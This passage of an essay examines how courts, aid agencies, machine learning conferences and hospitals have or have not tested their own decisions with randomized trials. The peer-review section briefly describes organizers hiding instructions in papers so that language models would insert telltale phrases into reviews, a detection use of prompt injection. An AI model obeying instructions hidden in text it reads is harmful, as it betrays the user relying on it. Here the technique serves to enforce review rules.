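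He tested this on the wages of migrants from 42 countries and the effect of private schools in 29. The local comparison was more accurate both times. However, he estimated the "true" effects by adjusting the same kind of local data, not from trials, and this probably favored the local comparison. An earlier test used trials of small loans in six countries. Local comparisons predicted the effect on profits better, while the average of all the trials predicted the effect on household consumption slightly better.

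This objection counts against borrowing results from abroad and is, if anything, a reason for an agency to run its own tests. The argument about growth is more relevant to judgment. A country changes its industrial strategy or exchange rate policy only occasionally, so the decisions Pritchett cares about most are also the hardest to test by lottery.

Some large policies can be randomized, though. Moss argued that no business would volunteer for blackouts to help a study of electricity supply. Karlan answered that governments can't connect every town at once, so they could choose the order by lottery.

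### After USAID closed

In 2022 Karlan got a chance to apply his views as head of the first Office of the Chief Economist at USAID, then the main American aid agency. In a 2025 Statecraft interview, *How to Fix Foreign Aid*, he says his office moved about $1.7 billion toward programs with stronger evidence or good evaluations. Many staff welcomed the help, but they were overworked, and evaluation could look like "one more thing to do."

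Karlan, who has spent his career promoting trials, was wary of using rigorous evaluations to hold staff to account. He argued that if a failed trial counts against the people who tried the idea, they will stop taking risks, and that an audit of whether the program was delivered is a better check. This is a serious argument, and the African field teams could have made it too.

The Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025. On February 26 it canceled thousands of USAID contracts, including some with researchers and regional offices of the Poverty Action Lab, according to J-PAL's *Reflecting on the end of USAID*. The agency closed on July 1. Karlan knows of no analysis of its effectiveness that informed the decision to close it. The freeze also interrupted medical research, and Public Citizen's *The Trump Administration’s Stop-Work Order and Funding Freeze* lists 32 clinical trials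 that the freeze probably affected.

Britain is cutting its aid budget too, from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027–28. France still has a fund that pays for tested ideas, and applications to it rose by 80% in 2025, according to Devex's *The DIV Fund*.

The French fund was modeled on Development Innovation Ventures, or DIV, a USAID unit that had supported more than 300 projects since 2010. DIV's former leaders reopened it in February 2026 as a private charity, with $48 million from two donors. Fortune (2026) reports that $20 million has gone to earlier recipients and that the charity hopes to give out $25 million a year, a little more than half of the old budget. The remaining $28 million would last just over a year at that rate. The economist Michael Kremer, the charity's scientific director, said the money fills only part of the gap.

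DIV gives small sums for pilots, more for rigorous tests, and the largest amounts to projects with strong evidence. This gives applicants a reason to test their projects, which Pritchett's advocate lacked. Kremer has estimated that the unit's early grants returned at least $17 in social benefits for each dollar, largely because other funders expanded some of the projects. Funders rarely try to evaluate their own choices this way. But the estimate covers only projects DIV funded, so it can't show whether the proposals it rejected would have done as well.

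## Courts: judges, lawyers and randomized trials

The African grant programs ran short of applicants, but courts rarely run short of cases. By the early 1970s American appeals courts had more than their judges could comfortably hear. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which takes most of its cases from New York City, tried a remedy and tested it in two randomized trials. One trial found no clear benefit, but the court kept the remedy and then stopped the other trial early. In The Practice, Jim Greiner of the Access to Justice Lab cites this as an example of lawyers' faith in their own judgment, but the judges' decisions look more reasonable in the original evaluations than in his account.

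### Five appeals that settled

In an appeal, each side files written arguments, and three judges then usually hear the lawyers in person. Appeals that reach this hearing, called oral argument, take the most judicial time. In 1973 Irving Kaufman, the Second Circuit's chief judge, drew five appeals at random from a group that seemed suited to private settlement. He met the lawyers himself, and all five appeals settled.

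Greiner points out that these lawyers faced the most powerful judge of the court that would otherwise decide their appeals. Even without help, 43% of the court's civil appeals from trial courts in the three years to mid-1974 ended before oral argument. Five typical appeals would all have ended early by chance only about 1.5% of the time ($0.43^5$), so Kaufman probably achieved something. But he had drawn his five from a promising group. If each had an 80% chance of ending early anyway, all five would have done so about one time in three.

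Chief Judge Kaufman wanted a staff lawyer to hold such meetings, but people disagreed about whether anyone other than a judge could persuade the parties. Kaufman himself asked for a test, writing to the Chief Justice that "testing under controlled conditions" might be the only way to find out. The Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts, gave $50,000 on condition that it could evaluate the program.

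### The trial of 1974–75

The program, the Civil Appeals Management Plan, began in April 1974. A staff lawyer, Nathaniel Fensterstock, met the lawyers in selected appeals, questioned their arguments and urged them to compromise or withdraw. *An Evaluation of the Civil Appeals Management Plan* (Goldman, 1977) describes months of negotiation over the trial. The Center's researchers wanted a judge to lead the meetings in one group of appeals, but the court worried that its new lawyer would not have enough to do. The two sides settled on three appeals with a meeting for every one without, and dropped the comparison with judge-led meetings that Kaufman had asked for.

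The random assignment was harder to manipulate than the colored pads in Minneapolis. When Fensterstock judged an appeal suitable, a colleague in New York entered it in a log and telephoned Washington, where a duplicate log held the assignments, so nobody in New York could see the next assignment in advance.

Of the 225 appeals assigned to a meeting, 54% reached oral argument, compared with 57% of the other 77. Chance could easily produce that gap. Yet when Fensterstock held a meeting and the appeal ended early, about two-thirds of the lawyers who answered the question believed the meeting was the cause. They could not see what would have happened without it, and 44% of the lawyers in the comparison group had discussed settlement with the other side without any meeting.

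According to Greiner, Kaufman had predicted a 25% fall in oral arguments and set 10% as the minimum for success. Goldman attributes a range of 15% to 25% to Kaufman and the 10% threshold to the evaluation itself. The trial was too small to test that minimum. It had a less than even chance of detecting a fall of 10 percentage points, and an 80% chance only if the fall was about 16 points or more. Goldman called the program neither proved nor disproved and recommended more trials.

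Keeping the program was therefore reasonable, but the court's praise for it was harder to justify. Greiner reports that in 1978 the court credited the program with making it the only federal appeals court to close more cases than it opened that year.

### The trial of 1978–79

The court hired another staff lawyer, Frank Scardilli, in 1977, and the next year its staff and outside advisers designed a larger trial that withheld the meetings from every third eligible appeal. The trial was meant to last a year, but the court abandoned it after six and a half months. Partridge and Lind (1983), in *A Reevaluation of the Civil Appeals Management Plan*, attribute this to "the reluctance of the court" to keep exempting a third of the appeals. Greiner says that Kaufman used his influence to end the trial. Partridge and Lind, who later analyzed the data at the court's request, do not mention this.

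| Group | Appeals | Reached oral argument |
|---|---|---|
| No meeting | 152 | 61.2% |
| Assigned to Fensterstock | 149 | 56.4% |
| Assigned to Scardilli | 169 | 46.2% |
| Both lawyers, weighted equally | 318 | 51.3% |

The fall of 9.9 points was barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 19.2 points. Greiner's claim that the program failed Kaufman's test, because 9.9 is less than 10, is too harsh. Partridge and Lind gave the two lawyers equal weight because the lawyers would handle equal numbers of appeals in the long run. Pooling the 318 appeals instead gives a fall of 10.2 points, which would have passed. If Kaufman meant a percentage of the arguments, the program comfortably beat the minimum, since a drop from 61.2% to 51.3% is 16% fewer arguments. The program fell short of 25% on either reading.

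Partridge and Lind estimated that the program spared the court about 100 arguments a year, roughly the work of 1.4 judges, for about $200,000. But the true number of arguments spared could have been from 2 to 192. Running the trial for a full year would have raised the number of appeals from 470 to perhaps 850 and cut the margin of error from about ±9.5 percentage points to about ±7.

The court did have a reason to stop. It now employed two lawyers to handle all the eligible appeals, so it was denying the comparison group a service that it believed in and could have provided. Campbell's defense of lotteries as a way to share out something scarce did not apply.

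In the 1974–75 trial, Fensterstock chose the appeals he thought promising, and his meetings reduced arguments by 3 points. In the 1978–79 trial, he took appeals as they came, apart from a few excluded types, and the reduction was 4.8 points. Both figures could be due to chance, but they give no sign that his selection helped.

In a foreword to the 1983 evaluation, the Center's director, A. Leo Levin, wrote that the program's potential was "so great" that everyone responsible for managing appeals should give it "serious consideration." Greiner quotes this as the judiciary's response to a failure, but he leaves out the evaluation's more careful advice. Partridge and Lind would have kept the program in New York, but they urged courts in different circumstances to introduce it with a comparison group. They warned that the people at the meetings would believe they were producing settlements even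 if they were only speeding up ones that would have happened anyway.

At least one other court, the Sixth Circuit, was willing to run a controlled experiment. After an internal study of a similar program proved inconclusive, it turned to the Federal Judicial Center, which designed the experiment. The New York program continued after both trials. In undated instructions recent enough to include a web address, the Second Circuit refers lawyers to the plan and tells them that the plan's staff may call them to a settlement conference.

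### Prosecutors who went to court to stop a trial

Prosecutors opposed a randomized trial in Broward County, Florida. In 1997 judges there were sending men convicted of minor domestic violence to group counseling. Researchers proposed to randomly assign some of them to a year of probation with six months of counseling and the others to probation alone. The judges initially supported the plan, according to Greiner, but prosecutors asked an appeals court to halt it, arguing that it was unethical and illegal because it would deny some victims the benefit of having their abusers counseled.

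The prosecutors lost. *Testing a Court-Mandated Treatment Program for Domestic Violence Offenders* reports that 447 men were assigned, all those convicted over five months, while the official summary of an earlier report, *Test of the Efficacy of Court-Mandated Counseling for Domestic Violence Offenders (2000)*, gives 404. The counseling ran for 26 weekly sessions. Greiner reports no significant difference between the groups in rearrests, further abuse or the men's attitudes, whether the data came from the men, the victims or official records.

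The prosecutors had assumed that counseling worked, which was what the trial was meant to test. Still, the result doesn't prove that counseling was useless. If the 404 men were split evenly and a quarter of those without counseling would have been rearrested, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if counseling cut that share to about 14%. A prosecutor could reasonably have thought a smaller benefit worth keeping. But if counseling did nothing, requiring it could have put victims at risk, since a woman might return to a man because he was attending.

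### Faith in professional judgment

Randomized trials are rare in law. Greiner (2019), in *The New Legal Empiricism & Its Application to Access-to-Justice Inquiries*, recalls compiling more than 100 studies of the effects of different levels of legal help, only about seven of which assigned people at random. He and Andrea Matthews had earlier offered two conjectures about why. Lawyers learn to argue for whatever goal a client brings them, so they may look for persuasive evidence more readily than for the truth. Society may also benefit when lawyers and judges seem certain, which is easiest for them when they are convinced.

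The conjecture about certainty resembles Meyer and Rowan's account of legitimacy. If people accept a verdict partly because the judge appears sure of it, a randomized trial that exposes the judge's doubts would make them less willing to accept verdicts, even if it finds nothing wrong. Greiner admits that neither conjecture is close to "bulletproof." Lawyers who run the legal departments of large companies argue less than courtroom lawyers and have a financial reason to find out what works, yet he sees almost no rigorous testing in those departments either.

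Greiner gave a plainer explanation in the Law360 interview *Getting Random With Harvard A2J Lab's Greiner*. In a randomized trial, he said, a lawyer or judge gives up a choice she would normally make, which challenges the idea that nobody could make it better. This explanation fits the Second Circuit only loosely, because the trials there took no decisions away from the judges. It fits the Florida prosecutors better, because they were sure that counseling helped.

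Lawyers can also object to randomization for reasons unrelated to pride. A lawyer owes loyalty to each client, so a client who learns that a coin toss decided how much help she got has a grievance, however much the study taught the lawyer about other people. A lottery deliberately treats similar people differently, although courts promise to treat like cases alike. A judge's decision also gets its authority from reasons that the losing side can ask for and challenge on appeal, and a coin toss has no such reasons.

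Holly Fernandez Lynch, Greiner and the law professor I. Glenn Cohen replied to such ethical objections in a 2020 article in *Science*, *Overcoming obstacles to experiments in legal practice*. In Harvard Law School's account of the article, Greiner and Cohen compare the objections to ones that medicine faced long ago. When nobody knows which of two options is better, they argue, assigning a person to one of them at random does that person no harm. When an option clearly helps but there isn't enough of it, someone has to go without, and choosing at random may be fairer than leaving the choice to the person who makes it now. Critics had accused Greiner of randomizing parachutes on a falling plane, and he answered that there are sometimes too few parachutes for everyone.

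The argument from scarcity is a good answer to the equal-treatment objection, because legal aid already treats like cases differently, and a lottery would at least give every applicant the same chance. Greiner says that lawyers deciding whom to represent often ask which cases they can win, not where a lawyer would change the result. Campos and colleagues saw the same mistake in officials who gave grants to firms that would have grown anyway.

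A legal aid office that is short of lawyers can draw lots among applicants, but a lawyer who has already taken someone's case can't cite the shortage as a reason to hold back help. Uncertainty about what would help the client is a better justification, provided that the lawyer really is uncertain. Neither argument answers the objection that legal decisions need reasons. The most promising way around that objection is to randomize the information a judge receives and leave the decision to the judge.

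### A risk score shown in some cases

The Dane County bail trial, described in the first section, did that. The judge there chooses between cash bail and release on a signature, and can add conditions such as drug testing or an order to stay away from someone. The Public Safety Assessment is a set of computed scores for the risk that a defendant will misbehave if released. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making (2020)* describes how researchers, including Greiner, gave the judge these scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The judge still decided every case and could ignore the recommendation.

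Greiner's 2019 article explains why the choice of cases had to be random. A judge free to choose when to consult the score might do so only in difficult cases. If defendants in difficult cases misbehave more often, the score would appear to make decisions worse.

Random assignment also removes the bias from selective labels, because the unseen outcomes cancel out when researchers compare the two groups, but hidden outcomes still make the estimate less precise. Suppose the judge releases 75% of defendants on a signature, a fifth of them misbehave, and the judge is wrong in 30% of all cases. If researchers could see every outcome, a trial with the 1,891 cases in Dane County would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 6 percentage points in the rate of wrong decisions. With the hidden outcomes, the change would have to be about 9.5 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no change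 in the Dane County trial, but it could have missed an improvement or a deterioration of several points.

The method also assumes that the score affects outcomes only through the judge's choice between cash bail and release on a signature. If a high score led the judge to add a condition such as monitoring to a signature release, and the monitoring kept the defendant out of trouble, the comparison would mix the effect of monitoring with the effect of cash bail. Cash bail also does not always mean jail, since some people can pay.

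The researchers could also run a shadow test by comparing the judge with the score in cases where the judge had not seen it. In 20.7% of those cases, the judge released someone on a signature although the score recommended cash bail. As in the microlender's shadow test, researchers can check the judge in these disagreements, but not in those where the judge demanded cash and the score recommended a signature. The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to evaluate score-only decisions indirectly.

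## Academic peer review: conferences that tested their own selection

The Second Circuit's judges cut short a trial of a program they believed in. Organizers of large machine learning conferences have been more willing to test their own judgment. They measured how consistently they select papers, published an embarrassing result and repeated the test seven years later.

### How a conference chooses papers

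Computer science conferences review full papers and can carry as much prestige as journals. NeurIPS is one of the largest in machine learning. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how it selected papers in 2021, when the four of them ran the selection as program chairs. NeurIPS received 9,122 papers that year and accepted 2,334, about a quarter. At least three unpaid reviewers rated nearly every paper from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. The authors replied, the reviewers discussed the paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommended a decision. Senior area chairs and the program chairs settled the difficult cases.

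A conference rejection can hurt an author's career. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, warn that people increasingly judge researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences, and that companies have begun to use the count in performance reviews. Young researchers have few papers, so one unlucky decision affects them most.

### The same papers, two committees

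Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, picked about a tenth of that year's 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one, the duplicate-panel design described in the first section. Before seeing the results, Lawrence guessed that the committees would disagree on 20% of the papers and Cortes guessed 25%. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166, or 26%.

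Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021. By then NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers, and researchers often complained that reviewing had become more random. Reviewers did not know that a paper had a second copy, and its authors found out just before seeing their reviews.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
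| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected disagreement if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Each committee would have turned down about half of the papers the other accepted. The disagreement rate was only 23% because both committees rejected most papers, and every shared rejection counts as agreement. The committees still did better than chance, since committees choosing at random in 2021 would have rejected 77% of each other's choices.

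The two committees agreed least about which papers deserved special presentations. One picked 29 and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

Many of the split decisions were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. But on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite verdicts, each unanimously. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the chairs who had handled split papers what the other committee had written. Of those who answered, 48% said the paper had been borderline, 45% stood by their own committee and 7% thought the other committee was right.

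The two experiments found no evidence that reviewing became noisier as the conference grew, but the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate change. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would also accept between 38% and 62% of the accepted papers. The 2021 experiment was flawed because some authors worked harder on their replies for the copy of their paper that had better scores.

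### What agreement can't show

If every paper had a correct verdict, the average error rate would be at least 11.5%, half the disagreement rate. It could be far higher, because committees can agree and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. They also argue that, since some errors are inevitable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, so that a kind of paper one committee misjudges has a chance with another. This is a good reason for a conference not to pursue consistency for its own sake.

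To find where the inconsistency came from, they split each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$, $f_i$ is the part of the score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous that reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's private opinion of that paper. The shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the private part 1.27. After correcting for generosity, half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

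Averaging three reviewers' scores cancels some of this variation. In a simulation based on these figures, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers the first had chosen. Real second committees accepted about half in both years, and the 2021 sample was large enough that chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The simulation left out committee discussions, in which one persuasive person may sway the decision either way.

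Researchers have no agreed measure of a paper's quality. In a 2021 survey of NeurIPS authors, even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. Cortes and Lawrence used citations as a rough substitute, counting them seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

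They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones, which may also have been true of the judges in Nigeria. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. Acceptance itself may also attract citations. Still, selective labels are less of a problem for conferences than for courts or lenders, because a rejected paper can succeed elsewhere. At least 427 of the 1,264 rejected papers appeared at another venue.

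### Trials of AI in reviewing

Conferences have also run randomized trials of changes to the review process. AIhub's *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer review process* (2020) describes a trial with about 1,500 papers and 2,000 reviewers at ICML, another large machine learning conference. It tested whether the decision on a paper depends on which reviewer speaks first in the discussion. More recent trials concern AI.

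Authors often complain about vague reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system of five language models that looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks. It sent suggestions privately to reviewers, who could ignore them. The researchers tested it on a random half of almost 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025.

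Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions and 9.4% of those in the control group. The first figure leaves out about 3,500 reviews in the feedback group that got no suggestions, mostly because they needed none. Even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for the whole group would be about 22%, more than double the control group's. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review 89 times out of 100, but those reviews came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

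The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The suggestions seem to have made reviews more useful to authors, but the trial can't show whether the conference chose better papers.

In 2026 ICML tested two rules on reviewers' use of language models, as Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. One rule banned the models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own wording, but not to judge the paper. The organizers took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule and randomly assigned a tenth of them to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about three percentage points.

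In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The organizers had also hidden instructions in the papers that made language models insert telltale phrases into reviews. They caught 398 reviewers this way and rejected 497 papers those reviewers had submitted. The ban still changed behavior somewhat. Among randomly assigned reviewers, detection software classified 48% of reviews under the ban as written by a human, compared with 35% under the looser rule. As in Minneapolis, the trial measured the effect of assigning a rule that people only partly followed.

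NeurIPS announced a trial for 2026 in which consenting reviewers work either alone or with one of two kinds of AI help.

### Why conferences were willing

These experiments were possible because conferences make thousands of similar decisions. NeurIPS could learn something from a tenth of its papers in a single year, while the proposal committee would need decades to learn as much. But medical schools and police forces also make thousands of decisions, and few have tested their judgment this way.

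The organizers' position probably mattered more. Program chairs are researchers who do the job for a short time, and the chairs of 2014 and 2021 were different people. They had mostly inherited the procedure, so a bad result would have done little to discredit them. The chairs of 2014 had also guessed roughly what they would find. Program chairs could order the experiment with the support of the conference's board, and a surprising result gave them something to publish, whereas Pritchett's advocate stands to lose support from a rigorous test.

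The results also showed how often committees disagreed without identifying which reviewers had been wrong, and in 2021 only the chairs and a few staff could see the data. Conferences do penalize individuals, but for conduct such as careless reviews or forbidden use of AI.

The design also removed most of the moral objection. In both years a paper was accepted if either committee wanted it, except that in 2021 it could still be rejected for a serious flaw. Authors in the experiment therefore had two chances of acceptance, though they had to write two replies. The 2021 rule let in 92 extra papers and raised the acceptance rate from 24.6% to 25.6%. The main burden fell on the unpaid reviewers and chairs, whose total workload grew by about 10%.

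Finally, the people involved were used to experiments. The 2021 call for papers included a notice to authors that the chairs would run randomized experiments on reviewing "as in past years." A first experiment may be hard to arrange, but later chairs can point to it as a precedent.

### What the results changed

The experiments have had less visible effect on how conferences choose papers. Cortes and Lawrence proposed that reviewers score clarity, rigor, significance and originality separately, and that the organizers decide how to weigh the scores. Beygelzimer and colleagues advised future chairs to think carefully before making the conference more selective. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of submissions in 2025, about the same share as before.

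In 2026 NeurIPS asked area chairs to write an early summary of the main concerns about each paper, threatened penalties for poor work and arranged discussions of shared standards. Its *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says the changes should make decisions more consistent. It calls them a pilot but mentions no comparison group. A third duplicate experiment could show whether consistency had improved.

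The number of submissions also strains conferences, and some now limit who may submit. NeurIPS received 30,709 papers in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). The paper compares reforms in a simulation that reproduces the committees' disagreements. In the simulation, a paper that truly ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 74% chance of acceptance today. Eight reviews per paper instead of three would raise that to 90%, but take nearly three times as many hours. A new ICLR rule for authors who have never published at a major venue would block 3.6% of papers without improving the selection.

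Quality in these figures means whatever reviewers agree on, so the figures have the same limits as the duplicate experiments. Still, they suggest that the chairs had a practical reason to keep the basic procedure, since the obvious way to reduce noise is more reviewing and reviewers are already scarce.

*The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ICLR reviews to estimate how often two committees would disagree, which lets a conference monitor noise without a second committee. With three reviewers per paper, the estimate matches the result of the 2021 experiment.

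### Research funders

Research funders, like conferences, rely on scientists to judge other scientists' work, but they have been slower to experiment. In *Research efficiency: Turn the scientific method on ourselves* (2012), published in *Nature*, the economist Pierre Azoulay called on funders to test their own practices. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American health research, was the obvious candidate. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012), in *NIH Peer Review*, noted that agencies around the world had long tried to copy its system. The NIH pays for trials of other people's programs, including the deworming trials in Kenya, but a proposal published by Brookings (2023) said that the agency had still not embraced experiments on itself.

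A large number of decisions and a scientific culture are therefore not enough to make an organization test its own selection. Funders have reasons to be more careful than conferences. A conference can accept every paper that either committee likes, but a funder with a fixed budget can't pay for every project that either panel likes. A rejected paper can also be resubmitted elsewhere quickly. In 2014 the deadline for another major conference fell six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions. A laboratory that loses a grant may have to dismiss staff before it can apply again. These are reasons for caution about changing who gets money, but they don't rule out a shadow test, in which a second panel judges the same applications without affecting the awards. That would take only the panel's time.

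Some funders award grants partly by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done so for some of its grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy have also adopted the method. Reviewers typically remove weak applications first, and a draw then decides some or all of the remaining choices. Other funders are interested. The Research on Research Institute's *'Lottery First' methods* announces a session for funders on replacing part of the usual ranking with random selection.

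A lottery can save reviewers from arguing over near-ties, but it tests their judgment only if the draw includes applications with a wide range of scores and the funder also follows the applicants who lost.

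## AI tools brought into existing professional decisions

The conferences that tested AI in reviewing were run by people who do experiments for a living. Hospitals, courts and companies are also adding AI to judgments they already make. A fair test is awkward for them because it requires making some decisions without the tool for comparison, and those decisions also show how good the professionals already were.

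An organization can avoid randomized evaluation of its own decisions by checking only the tool's accuracy. Suppose a hospital buys software that predicts which patients will get worse in the next day. Its analysts compare the predictions with what happened and find that 85% were right. That doesn't show whether patients do better with the software, because nurses may already have known who was in trouble, or may ignore the warnings. Similarly, a risk score made no difference to a Wisconsin judge's rate of wrong bail decisions.

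Once staff act on the warnings, even accuracy becomes hard to measure. If a doctor responds to a warning in time and the patient recovers, the analysts will count the warning as a false alarm. Intelligence agencies have the same problem with forecasts that prompt a government to act.

### What each explanation predicts

Organizations mostly use AI for decisions they make often, which removes much of the excuse that they have too few decisions to test. AI also makes testing less expensive. Organizations can run the software on thousands of old cases in an afternoon, and the professionals' verdicts on those cases are already on file. They can also run it on current cases without showing the professionals its output, which amounts to a shadow test at almost no cost. If small numbers and expense were the main obstacles, testing should now become common.

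Sample size can still be a problem when the outcome is rare. Suppose a warning tool cuts the death rate among hospital patients from 2% to 1.8%. By the formula in the first section, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would take more than seven years to enroll both groups, but eight such hospitals could do it in eleven months.

If self-protection is the obstacle, we would expect staff to be happy to check the tool, because its failure would embarrass the seller, but reluctant to allow a comparison group, because it would measure their own performance. If the obstacle is that testing is nobody's job, hospitals should leave it to the seller, and hospitals with more money should test more. If the obstacle is a lack of ground truth, hospitals should test only where the right answer eventually becomes known, as it does with cancer. If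 the obstacle is concern for legitimacy, hospitals should set up committees and write policies that reassure outsiders.

Doctors could raise the moral objection because they think every patient deserves the tool or because they think every patient deserves protection from it. Neither belief is a reason to refuse a silent run.

### What hospitals check

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The term covers any statistical model that classifies patients or gives them a risk score. Among the hospitals that used it, the answers about checking were:

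| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they checked none of their models. But only about half of the invited hospitals answered the survey, and those that neglect their software may have been less likely to answer. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes a study of 2023 data with lower figures, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. These are close to Chang and colleagues' figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models that year, so the two accounts probably agree.

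A hospital can do everything in the table without comparing patients treated with the tool to patients treated without it. Self-protection could explain this, since all these checks examine the software. The explanation that testing is nobody's job fits at least as well. The Minnesota researchers found that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them. In the government survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluation, yet the person answering, usually the head of information technology, often didn't know whether an evaluation had been done. Sharing responsibility this widely can leave nobody in charge, as happened with the crowd forecasts that American intelligence agencies neglected.

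Many hospitals may also never have separately decided to adopt these tools. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals that used them got at least some from the company that supplies their electronic records. Among customers of the largest such company, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. This arrangement would make a trial easier, because a company with hundreds of customers could switch on a new tool for them in random order, and no single hospital would have to supply enough patients.

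Randomized trials of AI assistance are scarce even in mammography, one of the most studied uses of medical AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, found eight studies that compared cancer detection with and without AI, of which three were randomized or paired prospective trials. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, only one randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening has reported results.

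### A trial in Swedish breast screening

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening that used AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

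The researchers followed the women for two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. This largely solves the problem of selective labels, because a cancer that screening missed often shows itself later. The final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the review gives the detection rates:

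| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI procedure also took 44% less reading work. The main test was whether it was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, which the researchers set at 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI procedure narrowly passed. AusDoc's headline overstates this result, since chance could easily produce the difference between 82 interval cancers with the AI procedure and 93 without it.

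The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light within two years, interval cancers should also have fallen by about 1.4, so most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would have appeared later or never. Finding a cancer that would have appeared later may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have appeared exposes her to unnecessary treatment. Both count as successes in the 80.5% figure.

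The trial measured radiologists' performance as well as the software's, and found that two radiologists working in the usual way detected about 74% of the cancers. Several things made that easier to accept. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, so a tool that saves reading time is less of a threat to them. Kristina Lång, who led the study, is a consultant in breast imaging. Cancer charities and the Swedish government funded the trial.

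The researchers also ran the trial to completion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. More cancers had been detected in the AI group, at 6.1 per 1,000 compared with 5.1, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If the researchers had stopped early, as the Second Circuit's judges did with their second trial, they would have been less certain about detection and would have had no results on interval cancers.

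Another trial in the ten-year review, ScreenTrustCAD, used the cheaper design in which both procedures judge the same cases. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer, which was within the margin for non-inferiority, and this result gives radiologists more reason to fear for their jobs than anything in MASAI.

### Prescriptions written by AI in Utah

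In October 2026 Utah let an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients in a one-year pilot. The company, Nolla Health, charges $4.99 a month. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI chooses among creams and other topical treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
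2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or one that the AI passed on to a person.

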